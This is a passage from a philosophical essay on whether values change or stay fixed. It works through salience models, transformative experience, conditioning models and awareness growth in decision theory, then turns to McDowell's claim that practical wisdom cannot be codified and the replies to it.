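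S is the set of dimensions that currently motivate a person. The model gives that person a separate preference ranking for every possible S, and two axioms connect these rankings.

- Only salient dimensions motivate. If two alternatives are alike on every dimension in S, the person is indifferent between them.
- Only differences motivate. In the simple version of this axiom, a newly salient dimension can change the preference between two alternatives only if they differ on it. The official version is weaker. If every possible addition to S would change the preference, the alternatives must differ on at least one dimension outside S.

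Dietrich and List prove that these axioms have a surprisingly strong consequence. Suppose that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that at least three dimensions could each produce a strict preference if nothing else mattered. Then the axioms hold if and only if the person ranks alternatives by the sum

u_S(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the dimensions j in S, xⱼ is the position of alternative x on dimension j, and vⱼ is a continuous function that gives the value of each position. The function for acidity is the same whether or not the drinker also cares about price. With ten dimensions there are 1,024 possible sets S, and without the axioms each might need its own utility function. With the axioms, ten simple functions are enough for all of them.

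To see why, take two wines that differ only on dimensions in S. Making the other dimensions salient cannot change the drinker's preference between them, because the wines are alike on those dimensions. The drinker therefore ranks them as if every dimension mattered. If two wines also differ outside S, the drinker doesn't care about those differences, so we can replace them with any features we like, as long as both wines get the same ones. Each ranking is therefore part of a single ranking, the one the drinker would have if every dimension mattered. In that ranking, features that two wines share never affect which comes first. The economist Gérard Debreu proved that a continuous ranking of this kind, with at least three dimensions that matter, must come from adding up a value for each dimension. Shared features add the same amount to both wines' totals and cancel out.

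Dietrich and List apply the model to a choice between two cars. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| | Value of convenience | Value of energy efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUV | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Small car | 5 | 7 | 12 |

A buyer who cares only about convenience chooses the SUV, by 8 to 5. If energy efficiency starts to matter as well, the buyer chooses the small car, by 12 to 10. Neither car has changed, and the buyer already knew that SUVs use a lot of fuel. Dietrich and List suggest that something like this happened to car buyers once climate change became a political issue. They acknowledge that petrol also became more expensive, but presume, without giving data, that this doesn't explain the whole shift.

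Their other main example is American voting. In 1960, income and class strongly predicted how people voted, but by 2000 race had become the main division between the parties, and several states had switched sides. Voters may have started to care about a different dimension of policy. But Dietrich and List admit that parties can change their positions too, and a voter who notices such a change has learned a fact.

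The model also covers learning, because Dietrich and List extend the theorem to lotteries. New information can then change the probabilities of an alternative's possible features while the values of those features stay the same. The doctor who switches drugs after an allergy test is a special case in which S never changes.

Dietrich and List argue against treating every change as learning, partly because considerations can stop mattering. Someone who grows rich may lose interest in how a policy affects the poor and become very attentive to luxury, while remembering everything they knew about poverty. Conditioning on new evidence never removes old evidence, so it has trouble explaining this change. An economist could still describe it as learning by dividing the outcomes more finely, for example into "lower poverty while I am poor" and "lower poverty while I am rich". Dietrich and List object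 that the person would then need beliefs and preferences about an unnaturally complicated set of possibilities.

The theorem gives defenders of fixed values some support, because the functions vⱼ never change. They could say that a person's real values are the ones they would act on if every dimension were salient, and that the car buyer had just not paid attention to efficiency. This is plausible if a reminder is enough to change the buyer's choice. It is less plausible for the rich person, who may listen carefully to an account of life in poverty and still not care. The model also cannot describe someone who always cared how sweet a wine was but used to like sweetness and now hates it, because one of the functions themselves would have to change.

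The additive formula predicts that a buyer who would choose the SUV if only convenience mattered, and also if only price mattered, will choose it when exactly those two things matter. We can test this if we can find out what motivates the buyer without inferring it from the choice. But Dietrich and List also allow the axioms to be read as only a guide to describing people correctly. On that reading, if a choice seems to break the formula, we conclude that we listed the wrong dimensions and merge two of them. No choice could then refute the model, which is the same fault critics found in Stigler and Becker's theory.

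### Choosing an experience that will change you

The businessman did not choose to be in a plane crash, but people do choose other experiences that may change what they value. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) considers a couple deciding whether to have their first child. Guides for prospective parents tell them to imagine life with and without a child and choose the one they would prefer. Paul argues that no decision made this way is rational, whether the couple have a child or not.

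Paul's argument relies on a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Until then, she cannot tell whether it will delight or terrify her. Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches you what something is like and you could not have learned this any other way. She calls an experience "personally transformative" if it radically changes what it is like to be you, perhaps by replacing your core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative, while having a first child is both for most people.

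To choose by expected utility, a person needs at least a rough value for each outcome. In Paul's example, the value of having a child depends mainly on what being its parent is like. People without children cannot know this, so Paul concludes that they have no rational basis for any value they assign, even if they happen to guess correctly. They also cannot use expected utility to decide rationally against having a child, because that requires the same comparison.

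Paul considers whether rules for choosing under ignorance could help. One such rule, maximin, is to take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't require probabilities, but it does require knowing how bad each outcome is. Describing the outcomes as "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" isn't enough, because the descriptions leave out how intense the delight or disgust would be.

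Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates our ignorance. *Transformative Experience*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports several of their replies. Harman argues that bringing up a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that someone who learned enough in this way has already had the transformative experience, so the same event may transform one person and not another. The replies are least convincing when applied to people who gain or lose a sense, since they may never have experienced anything similar.

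*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul in the same journal issue, argues that partial knowledge often lets people judge how likely they are to find an experience more or less desirable. Suppose someone gives a childless life utility 0, and thinks there is a 60% chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to them and a 40% chance that it would be worth −4. The expected utility of parenthood is then 4.4. Sarah Moss, whose view the encyclopedia entry also describes, points to a difficulty with taking such figures from other parents' reports. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous but only a tenth of those who refuse an epidural do, a woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. But the doctor's 5% for allergy has the same weakness, since the patient may belong to some unusual group. People can still reasonably use such estimates if they treat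 them with caution.

Paul's examples of Mary and Vegemite are compatible with fixed values. Someone who tastes Vegemite and hates it has learned something about an outcome, and may have disliked that sort of taste all along. Only personal transformation directly challenges the idea of fixed values. Suppose someone now gives a childless life utility 8 and parenthood utility 5, but would give them 4 and 9 after having a child. Whether they remain childless or have a child, they will think they chose well. Better information would not help, because they could know all four numbers in advance and still not know which pair to use.

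The 9 and the 8 come from different utility functions, so we can't compare them, just as we couldn't compare two travellers' utilities for Cardiff. The fact that 9 is more than 8 therefore doesn't show that they should have the child. A defender of fixed values could appeal to a deeper value, such as contentment, that applies to the person before and after. The defender would then need a way to measure contentment on one scale across the change.

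### Bradley's three models

Richard Bradley set out three models in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009). In the classical conditioning model, only a person's information changes. The Jeffrey conditioning model also allows changes in prior beliefs, and the generalised conditioning model allows changes in basic desires as well.

We can compare them using the example of a woman choosing between a walking holiday and a city break. A dry walk has utility 10 for her, a wet one 2, and the city 7 in any weather. At first she thinks the chance of rain is 25%.

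| What has changed | Chance of rain | Utility of a wet walk | Walking scores | City scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Information | 75% | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Prior beliefs | 50% | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Information and basic desires | 75% | 8 | 8.5 | 7 |

In the second row, she reads a forecast of rain and conditions on it, so she chooses the city. The classical model covers this case and the doctor's allergy test, but not a change of mind that starts without a definite piece of evidence.

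In the third row, she hasn't seen a forecast, but a friend persuades her that she is always too optimistic about the weather. She has learned nothing about this week. The Jeffrey model allows for this, but it holds her basic desires fixed. It therefore can't account for the businessman if he would answer every factual question the same way before and after the crash.

In the last row, she has read the forecast but has also come to enjoy walking in the rain. She chooses the walk, as she did at the start. Someone who watched only her choices would think nothing had happened, although both her beliefs and her desires have changed.

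Generalised conditioning also determines how a new desire spreads to more specific ones. Let V be the old desirability and W the new one. If the desirability of α changes, the desirability of α together with some further detail β becomes

W(α and β) = W(α) + [V(α and β) − V(α)]

The bracket is the amount β used to add, and the model keeps it fixed. If a hot lunch used to raise the value of a wet walk from 2 to 3, it now raises it from 8 to 9. This default is reasonable but can fail. If she liked the hot lunch only because it consoled her for the rain, it may now add nothing. The model then needs a finer division of the possibilities, as Jeffrey conditioning did when the doctor noticed that the test kit was out of date.

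The third model fits the most cases, but it describes only what should follow once the walker enjoys rain and does not explain why she came to enjoy it. An observer who can adjust both the beliefs and the desires attributed to the walker can also make the model fit almost any choice she makes. In an earlier paper, *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) modelled changes in preference on Jeffrey's treatment of changes in belief, and rejected the idea that preferences are a mechanical output of fixed desires and information. His models allow for people making up their minds about what they want, but they do not predict what people will decide.

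### Outcomes nobody had thought of

All three models start from a list of possibilities that the person already has in mind. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, asks what should happen when the list changes. In his example, a planner choosing where to build a nuclear power plant on an island hasn't thought of a tsunami. The planner's list might also be too coarse, including "a tsunami" without distinguishing one from the east from one from the west.

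Dietrich gives six axioms that generalise Savage's. He proves that people who satisfy them maximise expected utility at every level of awareness, and that they follow three rules when their awareness changes.

- The utilities of outcomes that stay on the list may change only in their zero and unit, so the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same.
- The probabilities of events that stay on the list all change in the same proportion. If one was four times as likely as another, it still is.
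- Enough probabilities never change at all. Dietrich interprets these as objective risks. The chance that a fair coin lands heads is a natural example.

If awareness never changes, the axioms reduce to Savage's and the theorem becomes Savage's own.

Suppose the planner at first expects a calm year with probability 80% and a stormy one with probability 20%. A coastal plant has utility 10 in a calm year and 6 in a stormy one, and an inland plant has utility 8 in any year. The coastal plant has the higher expected utility, 9.2 compared with 8. Then somebody mentions tsunamis, and the planner gives them a probability of 10%. By the second rule, the other probabilities fall to 72% and 18%, still in the ratio of four to one. If a flooded plant has utility u, the coastal plant's expected utility is now 8.28 + 0.1u. If a tsunami would not reach the inland plant, that plant's expected utility is still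 8, so it is the better choice whenever u is below −2.8.

Dietrich's rules leave the 10% and the value of u open because they constrain only what was already on the list. The decision depends mostly on what was missing from it. We can't check the natural assumption that the planner always thought a flooded reactor would be terrible and had just never considered one. In the earlier case of resistant bacteria, we could ask the doctor beforehand, but asking the planner about a tsunami makes the planner aware of tsunamis. The planner's answer might reflect a value the planner already had or one formed on hearing the question.

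Dietrich distinguishes people who overlook something from people who could not imagine it. If a cook forgets to ask how salty a dish will be, we can reasonably assume the cook already has a view about salt. That assumption is much harder to make about a flavour someone has never tasted and can't imagine, which is the situation Paul describes.

Dietrich also finds that utilities sometimes have to change, whatever scales we choose. Suppose a person thinks about outcomes A, B, E and F in January, A, B, C and D in February, and C, D, E and F in March. The gap in utility between A and B equals the gap between E and F in January, and the gap between C and D in February. In March, the gap between E and F is twice the gap between C and D. Any two months have only two outcomes in common, so we can always choose scales on which the utilities in those two months agree. But no single utility function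 fits all three months, because the gap between E and F would have to equal the gap between C and D to fit January and February, and be twice as large to fit March. The person's values therefore depend on which outcomes they are considering, although comparing any two months would not reveal this.

Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, bases a general argument on the limits of human minds. Nobody is born with a complete picture of everything that could happen, so everyone sometimes meets a situation they have no attitude to. Ammann concludes that forming an attitude to such a situation must count as a change in values. This sense of "change" is broader than the one in the businessman's case, because it includes adding a new value and refining an existing one, as when someone who thought honesty meant not lying comes to think that it also rules out misleading people with true statements. A defender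 of fixed values could accept this and still maintain that people rarely reverse a value they already hold.

Ammann anticipates the reply that the new attitude was already there in a hidden form, and answers that a real change is one that could have gone another way. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace. This example is weak because the two adults may want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. That would be a difference in beliefs, like the one between the gun policy experts. The example would be better if one of the adults refused to use force even when sure it would prevent more violence.

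### Whether values need complete worlds

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, questions whether a fixed utility function can sensibly describe anyone's values. On the view Demski criticises, the function assigns a number to every possible universe, described completely in terms of the best available physics. People would need a new function whenever physics improved, because the old one would be about things that no longer appear in the theory. Demski also argues that nobody ever finishes imagining a world, since they can always add another detail. Demski therefore prefers Jeffrey's theory, in which people value propositions such as "my friends are happy" and no proposition has to specify every detail of the world.

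A second objection is about computation. Suppose that someone gives utility 1 to a button being pressed at some time, and 0 to its never being pressed. No procedure that reads through the history of the world day by day could be sure of calculating this utility, because an unpressed button may still be pressed the next day. Jeffrey's theory needs only expected values, such as the probability that somebody will press the button, so it avoids the problem only when these can be calculated. If a machine runs a randomly chosen computer program and presses the button when the program halts, we can calculate the chance that this happens by any given day, but no procedure can calculate, to whatever accuracy we like, the chance that it ever happens. Critics add that Demski hasn't specified how observations should change the desirability of each proposition.

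A defender of utility functions can also reply that utility need not be about particles. Someone who cares about people has some idea of what a person is, and can keep caring about them while learning what they are made of. Discoveries in physics then change only beliefs about how people and other familiar things behave. This is a good answer for most discoveries, because they leave everyday concepts intact.

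A fixed utility function is less helpful when a discovery breaks a concept it depends on. Suppose a collector wants above all to own a painting by a particular old master, then learns that the master was really a workshop of six painters using one name. The collector has to decide whether a painting by any of the six will do. Their old utility function doesn't settle the question, because it was based on the master being one person. Demski thinks people face this kind of problem on a large scale, since they move between whole ways of describing the world, such as an economist's and a hippie's, and may never finish reconciling them. A defender of fixed utility functions can answer that this only shows how incoherent human preferences are, and that we should model people's preferences as changing over time. That defender preserves the utility function as an ideal but concedes that real people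 don't keep the same one.

### The search for a deeper value

Defenders of fixed values answer all these cases by saying that the values that changed were not the basic ones. One of Ammann's examples is Garry, who comes to love poetry. A defender can say that Garry always wanted pleasure and has learned that poetry provides it. Poems are then a means to something he already wanted, as the car keys were for the person who wanted chocolate.

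Ammann mainly objects that we can always find a deeper value of this sort. We can explain a change in someone's taste for chocolate by a fixed taste for good food, and a change in their taste for food by a fixed desire for pleasure. But the more general the value, the less it helps us predict. Knowing that Garry wants pleasure doesn't help us guess whether he will like jazz. Ammann also complains that these explanations are a poor way to discuss what matters. A friend who describes what she finds in a poem is more likely to interest Garry than one who calls poetry an effective strategy for getting pleasure. This may be true, but it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong.

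The first objection is the more serious one. We can give the businessman a utility function that assigns 1 to running a company if he has never been in a plane crash, 1 to working for charity if he has, and 0 to everything else. This function never changes, and it fits all his choices. But if the crash had made him take up golf instead, we could have replaced "working for charity" with "playing golf", and the function would have fitted just as well. So the existence of a fixed function that matches someone's choices is no evidence that their values stayed the same.

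To make their answer testable, defenders would have to name the deeper value and its utilities before the change, and measure the relevant beliefs separately. The life-expectancy explanation of the businessman's change meets this standard. It predicts that he would have chosen charity before the crash if a doctor had convinced him that his chance of reaching old age was only 50%. It also predicts that he will go back to business if he becomes convinced that his chance is 90% after all. If he stays with the charity even then, something other than the belief now keeps him there, though the belief may have started the change.

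Another test is to give the same facts to somebody who hasn't had the experience. If a second businessman with the same values reads everything the first one learned and also turns to charity, information is probably enough to explain the change. If he doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because Paul would say that some information comes only with the experience. A defender of fixed values who relies on this reply needs to specify what the crash taught the survivor, because otherwise the same reply will excuse every failed prediction.

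People who believe that values change should accept a similar burden, since "it became salient" can explain any choice in hindsight as easily as "tastes changed". Researchers could test the idea with car buyers. They could first check that the buyers already know how much fuel each car uses, then remind a random half of the figures and ask everyone to choose a car. Afterwards, they could ask all the buyers to estimate fuel costs, future petrol prices and the effects of emissions. If the reminded buyers chose small cars more often but gave the same estimates as the others, a change in what mattered to them would explain the result better than a change in those beliefs. A reminder may wear off within the hour, though, so the researchers would need to repeat the questions some months later to see whether the buyers' values had changed or only their attention.

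## The view that practical wisdom cannot be put into a rule

Someone can deny that wise people follow a fixed rule and still think their values never change. Aristotle thought that general statements about how to act are true only for the most part, so a wise person has to judge each case individually. Some of his modern followers conclude that wise choices vary with circumstances in ways no formula could capture.

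Aristotle called this ability *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) explains it by comparing a good adult with a teenager. Both have good intentions, but the teenager is more likely to make mistakes in acting on them. The adult knows more about people and the consequences of actions, which a decision theorist would count as having better beliefs. The adult also recognises which features of a situation matter most, which is harder to classify as either a belief or a utility.

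Aristotle also distinguished wisdom from cleverness. Swartwood (2022), in *Philosophical Foundations for the Study of Wisdom*, explains that clever people are good at getting what they want but may want the wrong things. A swindler can maximise expected utility, so the formula could capture wisdom in Aristotle's sense only if it came with a wise person's utilities. Tsai (2022), in *Practical Wisdom, Well-Being, and Success*, is closer to decision theory, treating wisdom as a skill in living well and living well as success in one's aims.

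### McDowell's argument

Later writers on this subject usually start from the argument in McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979), which begins with kindness. Kind people notice that a situation calls for a certain response, and that is their whole reason for giving it, whereas a lioness defending her cubs acts from blind habit. McDowell compares the kind person's sensitivity to perception.

Kindness takes more than a readiness to spare people's feelings, because sometimes another person's rights matter more. Suppose a manager will upset one employee by promoting another who has earned it. A kind manager has to recognise that the second employee's claim to the promotion matters more than the first employee's feelings, and so needs a sense of fairness too. Any two concerns can arise in the same situation, so McDowell concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all. On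 this view, kindness, fairness and courage are aspects of a single ability to see what a situation requires.

McDowell finds it implausible that people with practical wisdom deduce what to do from a general principle and the facts of the case. He doubts that any reasonably adult outlook could be reduced to such a principle. However carefully people drew up a code, they would sooner or later meet a case in which applying it mechanically struck them as wrong. This could happen without their changing their minds, because the code may never have captured what they thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of a principle against killing, which needs an exception for self-defence, which in turn needs an exception for people who use far more force than they need.

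McDowell argues that people can be entitled to say they judge consistently even if they can't state their principle. He uses an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil told to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that this is the same procedure as before. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1,000 fits both the normal understanding of "add 2" and this strange one. Anything the pupil said about the rule would also fit both, because we would have to interpret those words too. We are rightly confident that other people will write 1,002 after 1,000. McDowell holds that this confidence rests on our shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, not on detecting a formula that works mechanically in their minds. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, we can't dismiss wise judgments as inconsistent just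 because they depend on it more obviously.

This part of the argument removes an objection but doesn't prove that wisdom has no formula. "Add 2" is a short formula that almost anyone can apply, and McDowell accepts that we can use it to explain each step in the series. He bases his claim that wisdom has no such formula mainly on our experience of drawing up codes and finding exceptions to them.

McDowell's example of a wise choice is someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. We can explain the choice by the person's concern for friends and their awareness that this friend needs comforting. But the same explanation would fit someone who comforted the friend while thinking that they ought to be somewhere else. To understand the choice as wise, we also need to know why this concern prevailed over the others. A ranking of concerns would tell us, but McDowell denies that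 anyone could set one in advance for every situation, even with a separate ranking for each type. For McDowell, the wise person sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters here. The attractions of the party are "silenced" rather than outweighed, which means that in this situation they give the person no reason to go.

### The decision theorist's answer

A decision theorist can agree that "comfort a friend in trouble" has exceptions and explain them by differences in the facts. Suppose a person assigns a utility of 10 to comforting the friend and 3 to going to a party, and assume for now that these add up. The friend has an 80% chance of feeling better with a visit and a 10% chance without one. Visiting then has an expected utility of 8, and the party has 3 + 1 = 4. If the friend's sister is already there, the friend's chance of feeling better without a visit rises to 70%. The party's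 expected utility becomes 3 + 7 = 10, so the person should go to the party. A rule that starts from utilities and probabilities gives the right answer in both cases, while a principle that maps situations straight to actions does not.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe a case in which new facts reverse the verdict twice. We hear that somebody broke a promise and judge the action wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. Finally we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again. Someone who valued promises and lives in the same way throughout would make all three judgments, just as the flat buyer had reason to follow opposite proverbs in different markets.

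This is a good answer to the charge that every principle has exceptions, but it relies on the 10 and the 3. Suppose the friend is miserable because he has been caught cheating a business partner, and would be comforted only by hearing that he did nothing wrong. The 10 was for comforting a friend, and it is doubtful whether comforting him with a lie is worth as much. The decision theorist can treat honest comfort and comfort by a lie as separate outcomes, each with its own utility. But the original numbers don't determine the new ones, so the person has to think about this particular case to find them. McDowell would say that the utility function is the same ranking of concerns he thought impossible to write down.

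Silencing creates a similar difficulty. If the party is exceptional and worth 8 instead of 3, and the friend is alone, the total is higher for the party, by 9 to 8. Someone for whom the friend's distress silences the party's appeal would still visit. Expected utility theory can allow for this, because its outcomes are full descriptions and "enjoying the party while a friend suffers alone" can have a low utility of its own. But we then need a separate number for each combination of circumstances, rather than one for friends and another for parties.

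In a footnote, McDowell suggests that people who think something like utilitarianism must be right make two mistakes. They assume that there must be a procedure for deciding what to do, and that practical reason must serve desires anyone could understand, whatever their outlook. The second objection doesn't apply to decision theory, since a utility function can include any concern at all. The first applies only to those who think we could write the function down and use it to replace judgment.

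### Three things a rule might be

The dispute is confusing because "wisdom follows a rule" can mean that some function maps situations to wise actions, that this function has a short description, or that someone without a wise person's sensibility could apply it.

| Claim | Support from decision theory | McDowell's position |
|---|---|---|
| A function exists | Strong, if the wise person's preferences obey the axioms | He can accept it |
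| It has a short description | Only for the step from utilities and probabilities to a choice | He denies it |
| An outsider could apply it | Only for the arithmetic | He denies it |

A list of verdicts is enough to make the first claim true. The list would describe every possible situation in full, with the wise action beside it, or all of them if there are several. Such a list is a function as long as situations that are exactly alike get the same verdict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this follows from the widely accepted principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. But tossing a coin once for every possible situation and writing down the results would also produce a function, so the existence of a function doesn't show that the verdicts have anything in common.

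Decision theorists can show more than this if the wise person's preferences obey their axioms. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would soon rank visiting above the party, the party above working late, and working late above visiting. No utility function fits that cycle unless someone redescribes the outcomes. So the axioms require a wise person's choices to be coherent, but they don't require the utilities behind those choices to be simple.

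A rule that covers every situation can exist without being short. Suppose that 20 features of a situation might matter, each either present or absent, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If each feature always counted for the same amount, 20 weights and a threshold would be enough to answer every yes-or-no question about what to do. If features can change one another's importance in any way, we may need a separate entry for every combination. A list of yes-or-no verdicts would then be 1,048,576 binary digits long, and there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 such lists. Fewer than 2 to the power of 1,000,000 descriptions have under a million binary digits, so almost none of the lists can be shortened by even 5%.

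Wise verdicts are presumably more orderly than a typical list, but that needs a separate argument, which the formula for expected utility doesn't provide. The formula is like an instruction to add up the prices in a shopping basket, which is short but useless without a price list. Dietrich and List's theorem does guarantee the equivalent of a short price list, because it gives each dimension a fixed value. It could represent silencing by removing the party from the set of dimensions that currently motivate the person. But the theorem contains no rule for deciding which dimensions to remove, and McDowell thinks nobody can codify that judgment.

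A short description can also be useless to an outsider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that virtue ethicists can offer many rules, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is uncharitable". These short rules are often helpful, but people need some understanding of honesty and charity to apply them. McDowell expects any general formula for wise action to contain terms that raise hard cases of their own. The complete list of verdicts would be far too long to print, but an outsider with unlimited patience could use it if it described every situation in plain physical terms.

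According to the encyclopedia, utilitarians and defenders of moral rules commonly hoped for a code that would settle every case and that even people without virtue could apply correctly. When philosophers turned to medical ethics in the 1960s and 1970s, those who agreed on the general rules often disagreed about particular controversies. Many concluded that applying rules takes sensitivity and experience, and gave up the claim that people without virtue could do it. The disagreement is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems, because some of the philosophers may have disagreed about the facts, as the gun policy experts did.

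### Whether there must be a pattern to learn

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that wise verdicts must have something in common. We learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. No finite person could learn an endless list with no pattern, so right actions must share some feature or combination of features.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy replies that people can learn a word from typical cases. Birds typically fly and have feathers, but penguins can't fly and some chicks have no feathers. We still recognise them as birds because they have enough of the typical features. Dancy thinks we may learn "right" in the same way. But this resemblance is itself a sort of pattern. If we could list the typical features and state how much each counts, we would have a fairly short rule. Dancy's reply helps McDowell only if judging the resemblance also requires sensitivity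 to the particular case.

A better reply is that the pattern may be visible only to people who share the relevant concerns. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give the example of tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but physics has no way of grouping them together. We can group them as "tools for opening tins", but that description would mean nothing to someone who didn't know what tins were for. Kind actions may be similar. Someone who cares about other people's feelings and rights can see plenty that these actions have in common, but they may have nothing in common that we could state in neutral terms. That would explain how we can learn the word "kind" even though people without those concerns cannot apply it.

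Defenders of a pattern can also point out that a wise person has a finite brain, so some finite description of that brain would predict their judgments. McDowell allows that a physiological mechanism might explain why people go on as we expect. But a description of billions of connections between nerve cells is not short, and it would predict the judgments without giving anyone a reason to agree with them.

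In *Principled Ethics*, Ridge and McKeever (2006) accept that whether something counts as a reason can depend on the context, but argue that if practical wisdom is possible at all, we can and should codify morality in a manageable set of principles. They admit that we may not have these principles yet, so past failures to codify morality don't refute their view. We would still be more confident in it if somebody produced the principles.

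Swartwood reports a comparison the philosopher Julia Driver makes between wisdom and language. Native speakers can be fluent without being able to justify what they say by rules of grammar, and Driver thinks wise people may likewise be unable to explain their choices. But linguists have written down many rules that fluent speakers follow and could not have stated, so the fact that wise people can't state a principle is weak evidence that there isn't one. Still, nobody becomes fluent just by memorising a grammar book.

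### Wallace's defence of principles

Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, argues that McDowell attacks a caricature, because defenders of general principles don't have to think that people can apply them mechanically. Immanuel Kant's test, for example, asks whether a person could will that everyone act on the same policy. The test may establish that people ought to help each other, but they still need judgment and imagination to see what would help a particular person in a particular culture. So the fact that people can't apply general principles mechanically is no reason to think that none are correct.

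Wallace also thinks that McDowell's phrase "conception of how to live" is misleading. He doubts that any general principle could specify a complete view of the good life, including how much to care about music or a career. But moral principles have the more modest purpose of limiting what people may do in pursuit of their ends, and Wallace sees no general reason why we couldn't state those limits. His main example is T. M. Scanlon's proposal that people should act in ways they could justify to others on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

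This is a strong defence of moral principles, but it doesn't help someone who wants to write down a wise person's utility function. That function has to rank everything the person cares about, including the things that moral limits leave open, so it is much closer to the complete view of the good life that Wallace doubts we could specify.

Wallace then tries to make McDowell's alternative as plausible as possible. Suppose a driver on the way home stops to help a stranger push a car out of a snow bank. If the driver had been taking a badly injured friend to hospital, stopping would have been wrong. We expect a wise driver to be able to explain the difference, even without a general principle that covers every other case. Wallace therefore compares a wise person to a wine expert, who can say what is good about each bottle but has no formula for good wine.

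Wallace sees two problems with this comparison, though he doesn't present either as decisive. We trust wine experts because they largely agree, whereas people who seem equally virtuous disagree about how much to give to charity or sacrifice for a friend. If McDowell replies that each community has its own experts, it is unclear why outsiders should care what those experts think. General principles could give people who disagree a common framework for argument, which would be a good reason to look for them but isn't evidence that we will find them. McDowell can also answer that moral truth is very hard to see clearly, so we should expect disagreement even among people who are trying to see it.

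### Requirements that can be outweighed

Another way to defend codes is to make their rules less strict. Philosophers distinguish an absolute principle, such as "lying is always wrong", from a "pro tanto" one, such as "the fact that an action is a lie always counts against it". Lying to save a life is a counterexample to the absolute principle but not to the pro tanto one, because the lie still counts against the action, though saving the life counts for more. Peter Shiu-Hwa Tsu uses this distinction in a chapter of *Virtue's Reasons*, edited by Birondo and Braun (2017). Tsu describes four ways rules might enter a virtuous person's reasoning, and argues that virtue is uncodifiable only on McDowell's conception of it. If virtue requires people to weigh pro tanto principles, we may be able to write down its requirements.

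But we could write down every requirement and still not know what to do. A code might state that lying counts against an action and that sparing someone pain counts in its favour, without settling whether to tell a dying man that his son is in prison. To settle that, we need to know how much each consideration weighs, which may depend on what else is true, and sometimes a consideration seems to have no weight at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a bluffing game whose rules allow players to lie to each other. A lie in such a game doesn't seem even slightly wrong, so the pro tanto principle that lying counts against an action needs an exception too, and McDowell can ask whether the list of exceptions would ever end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a stronger view, held by some of his allies, that principles are at best crutches,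 which a morally sensitive person would not need and which may even lead people into error.

However, McDowell's account of courage offers Tsu's side some support. In this account, brave people don't weigh the danger against the good they can do, because once they see that they must act, the danger is no longer a reason to run away. But McDowell concedes in a note that whether courage requires facing a risk depends partly on how grave the risk is compared with the importance of the goal, which sounds very much like weighing. This silencing of the danger may describe how a decision feels to a brave person after the weighing is over, in which case it is no objection to a theory that adds up reasons.

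### One wisdom and many ways of life

Schuringa (2022), in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, holds that practical wisdom stays the same while ethical outlooks vary. McDowell sometimes writes as if wisdom were one of several outlooks that a moral education might produce. For Schuringa, wisdom is the general ability to tell what matters, and people exercise it through whatever outlook they have. That outlook belongs to a particular culture and can change.

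Schuringa uses the example of Plenty Coups, chief of the Crow people of North America. It comes from the philosopher Jonathan Lear, who reconstructs the chief's outlook without claiming to know what he actually thought. In traditional Crow life, warriors showed courage partly by "counting coups", which included laying claim to territory and being ready to die rather than give it up. When white settlement ended this kind of warfare, there was no longer any such thing as counting coups. In Lear's account, Plenty Coups came to see courage as the willingness to listen to hard truths, and led his people towards a life centred on education. Schuringa argues that Plenty Coups's wisdom stayed the same throughout, and that only the circumstances he had to respond to changed.

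Schuringa's view resembles the decision theorist's picture of fixed values and changing facts, but the fixed part is an ability to recognise what is important, which is not a set of numbers and may not have a short description. A decision theorist could say that Plenty Coups always wanted his people to flourish, and that warfare and education were two means to that end. But in Lear's account, Plenty Coups was leading them towards a good life that he could not yet conceive of, so it is hard to see how he could already have assigned it a utility.

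It is also hard to test whether this ability stayed the same. Schuringa notes that the Sioux chief Sitting Bull responded to a similar predicament with defiance, and leaves open whether that was more courageous. If both chiefs were wise, wisdom did not determine what to do even in such similar circumstances. If only one was, we need a way to tell which, and the claim that wisdom never changes does not provide one.

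## Whether beliefs and values can be measured separately

Ordinary bets cannot separate a person's beliefs from their values, so an observer needs a second source of information about one of the two. The observer might ask people what they believe, specify the probabilities in an imaginary case, or watch what people do when they can influence events. Each method can work, but only with an extra assumption that is hard to check.

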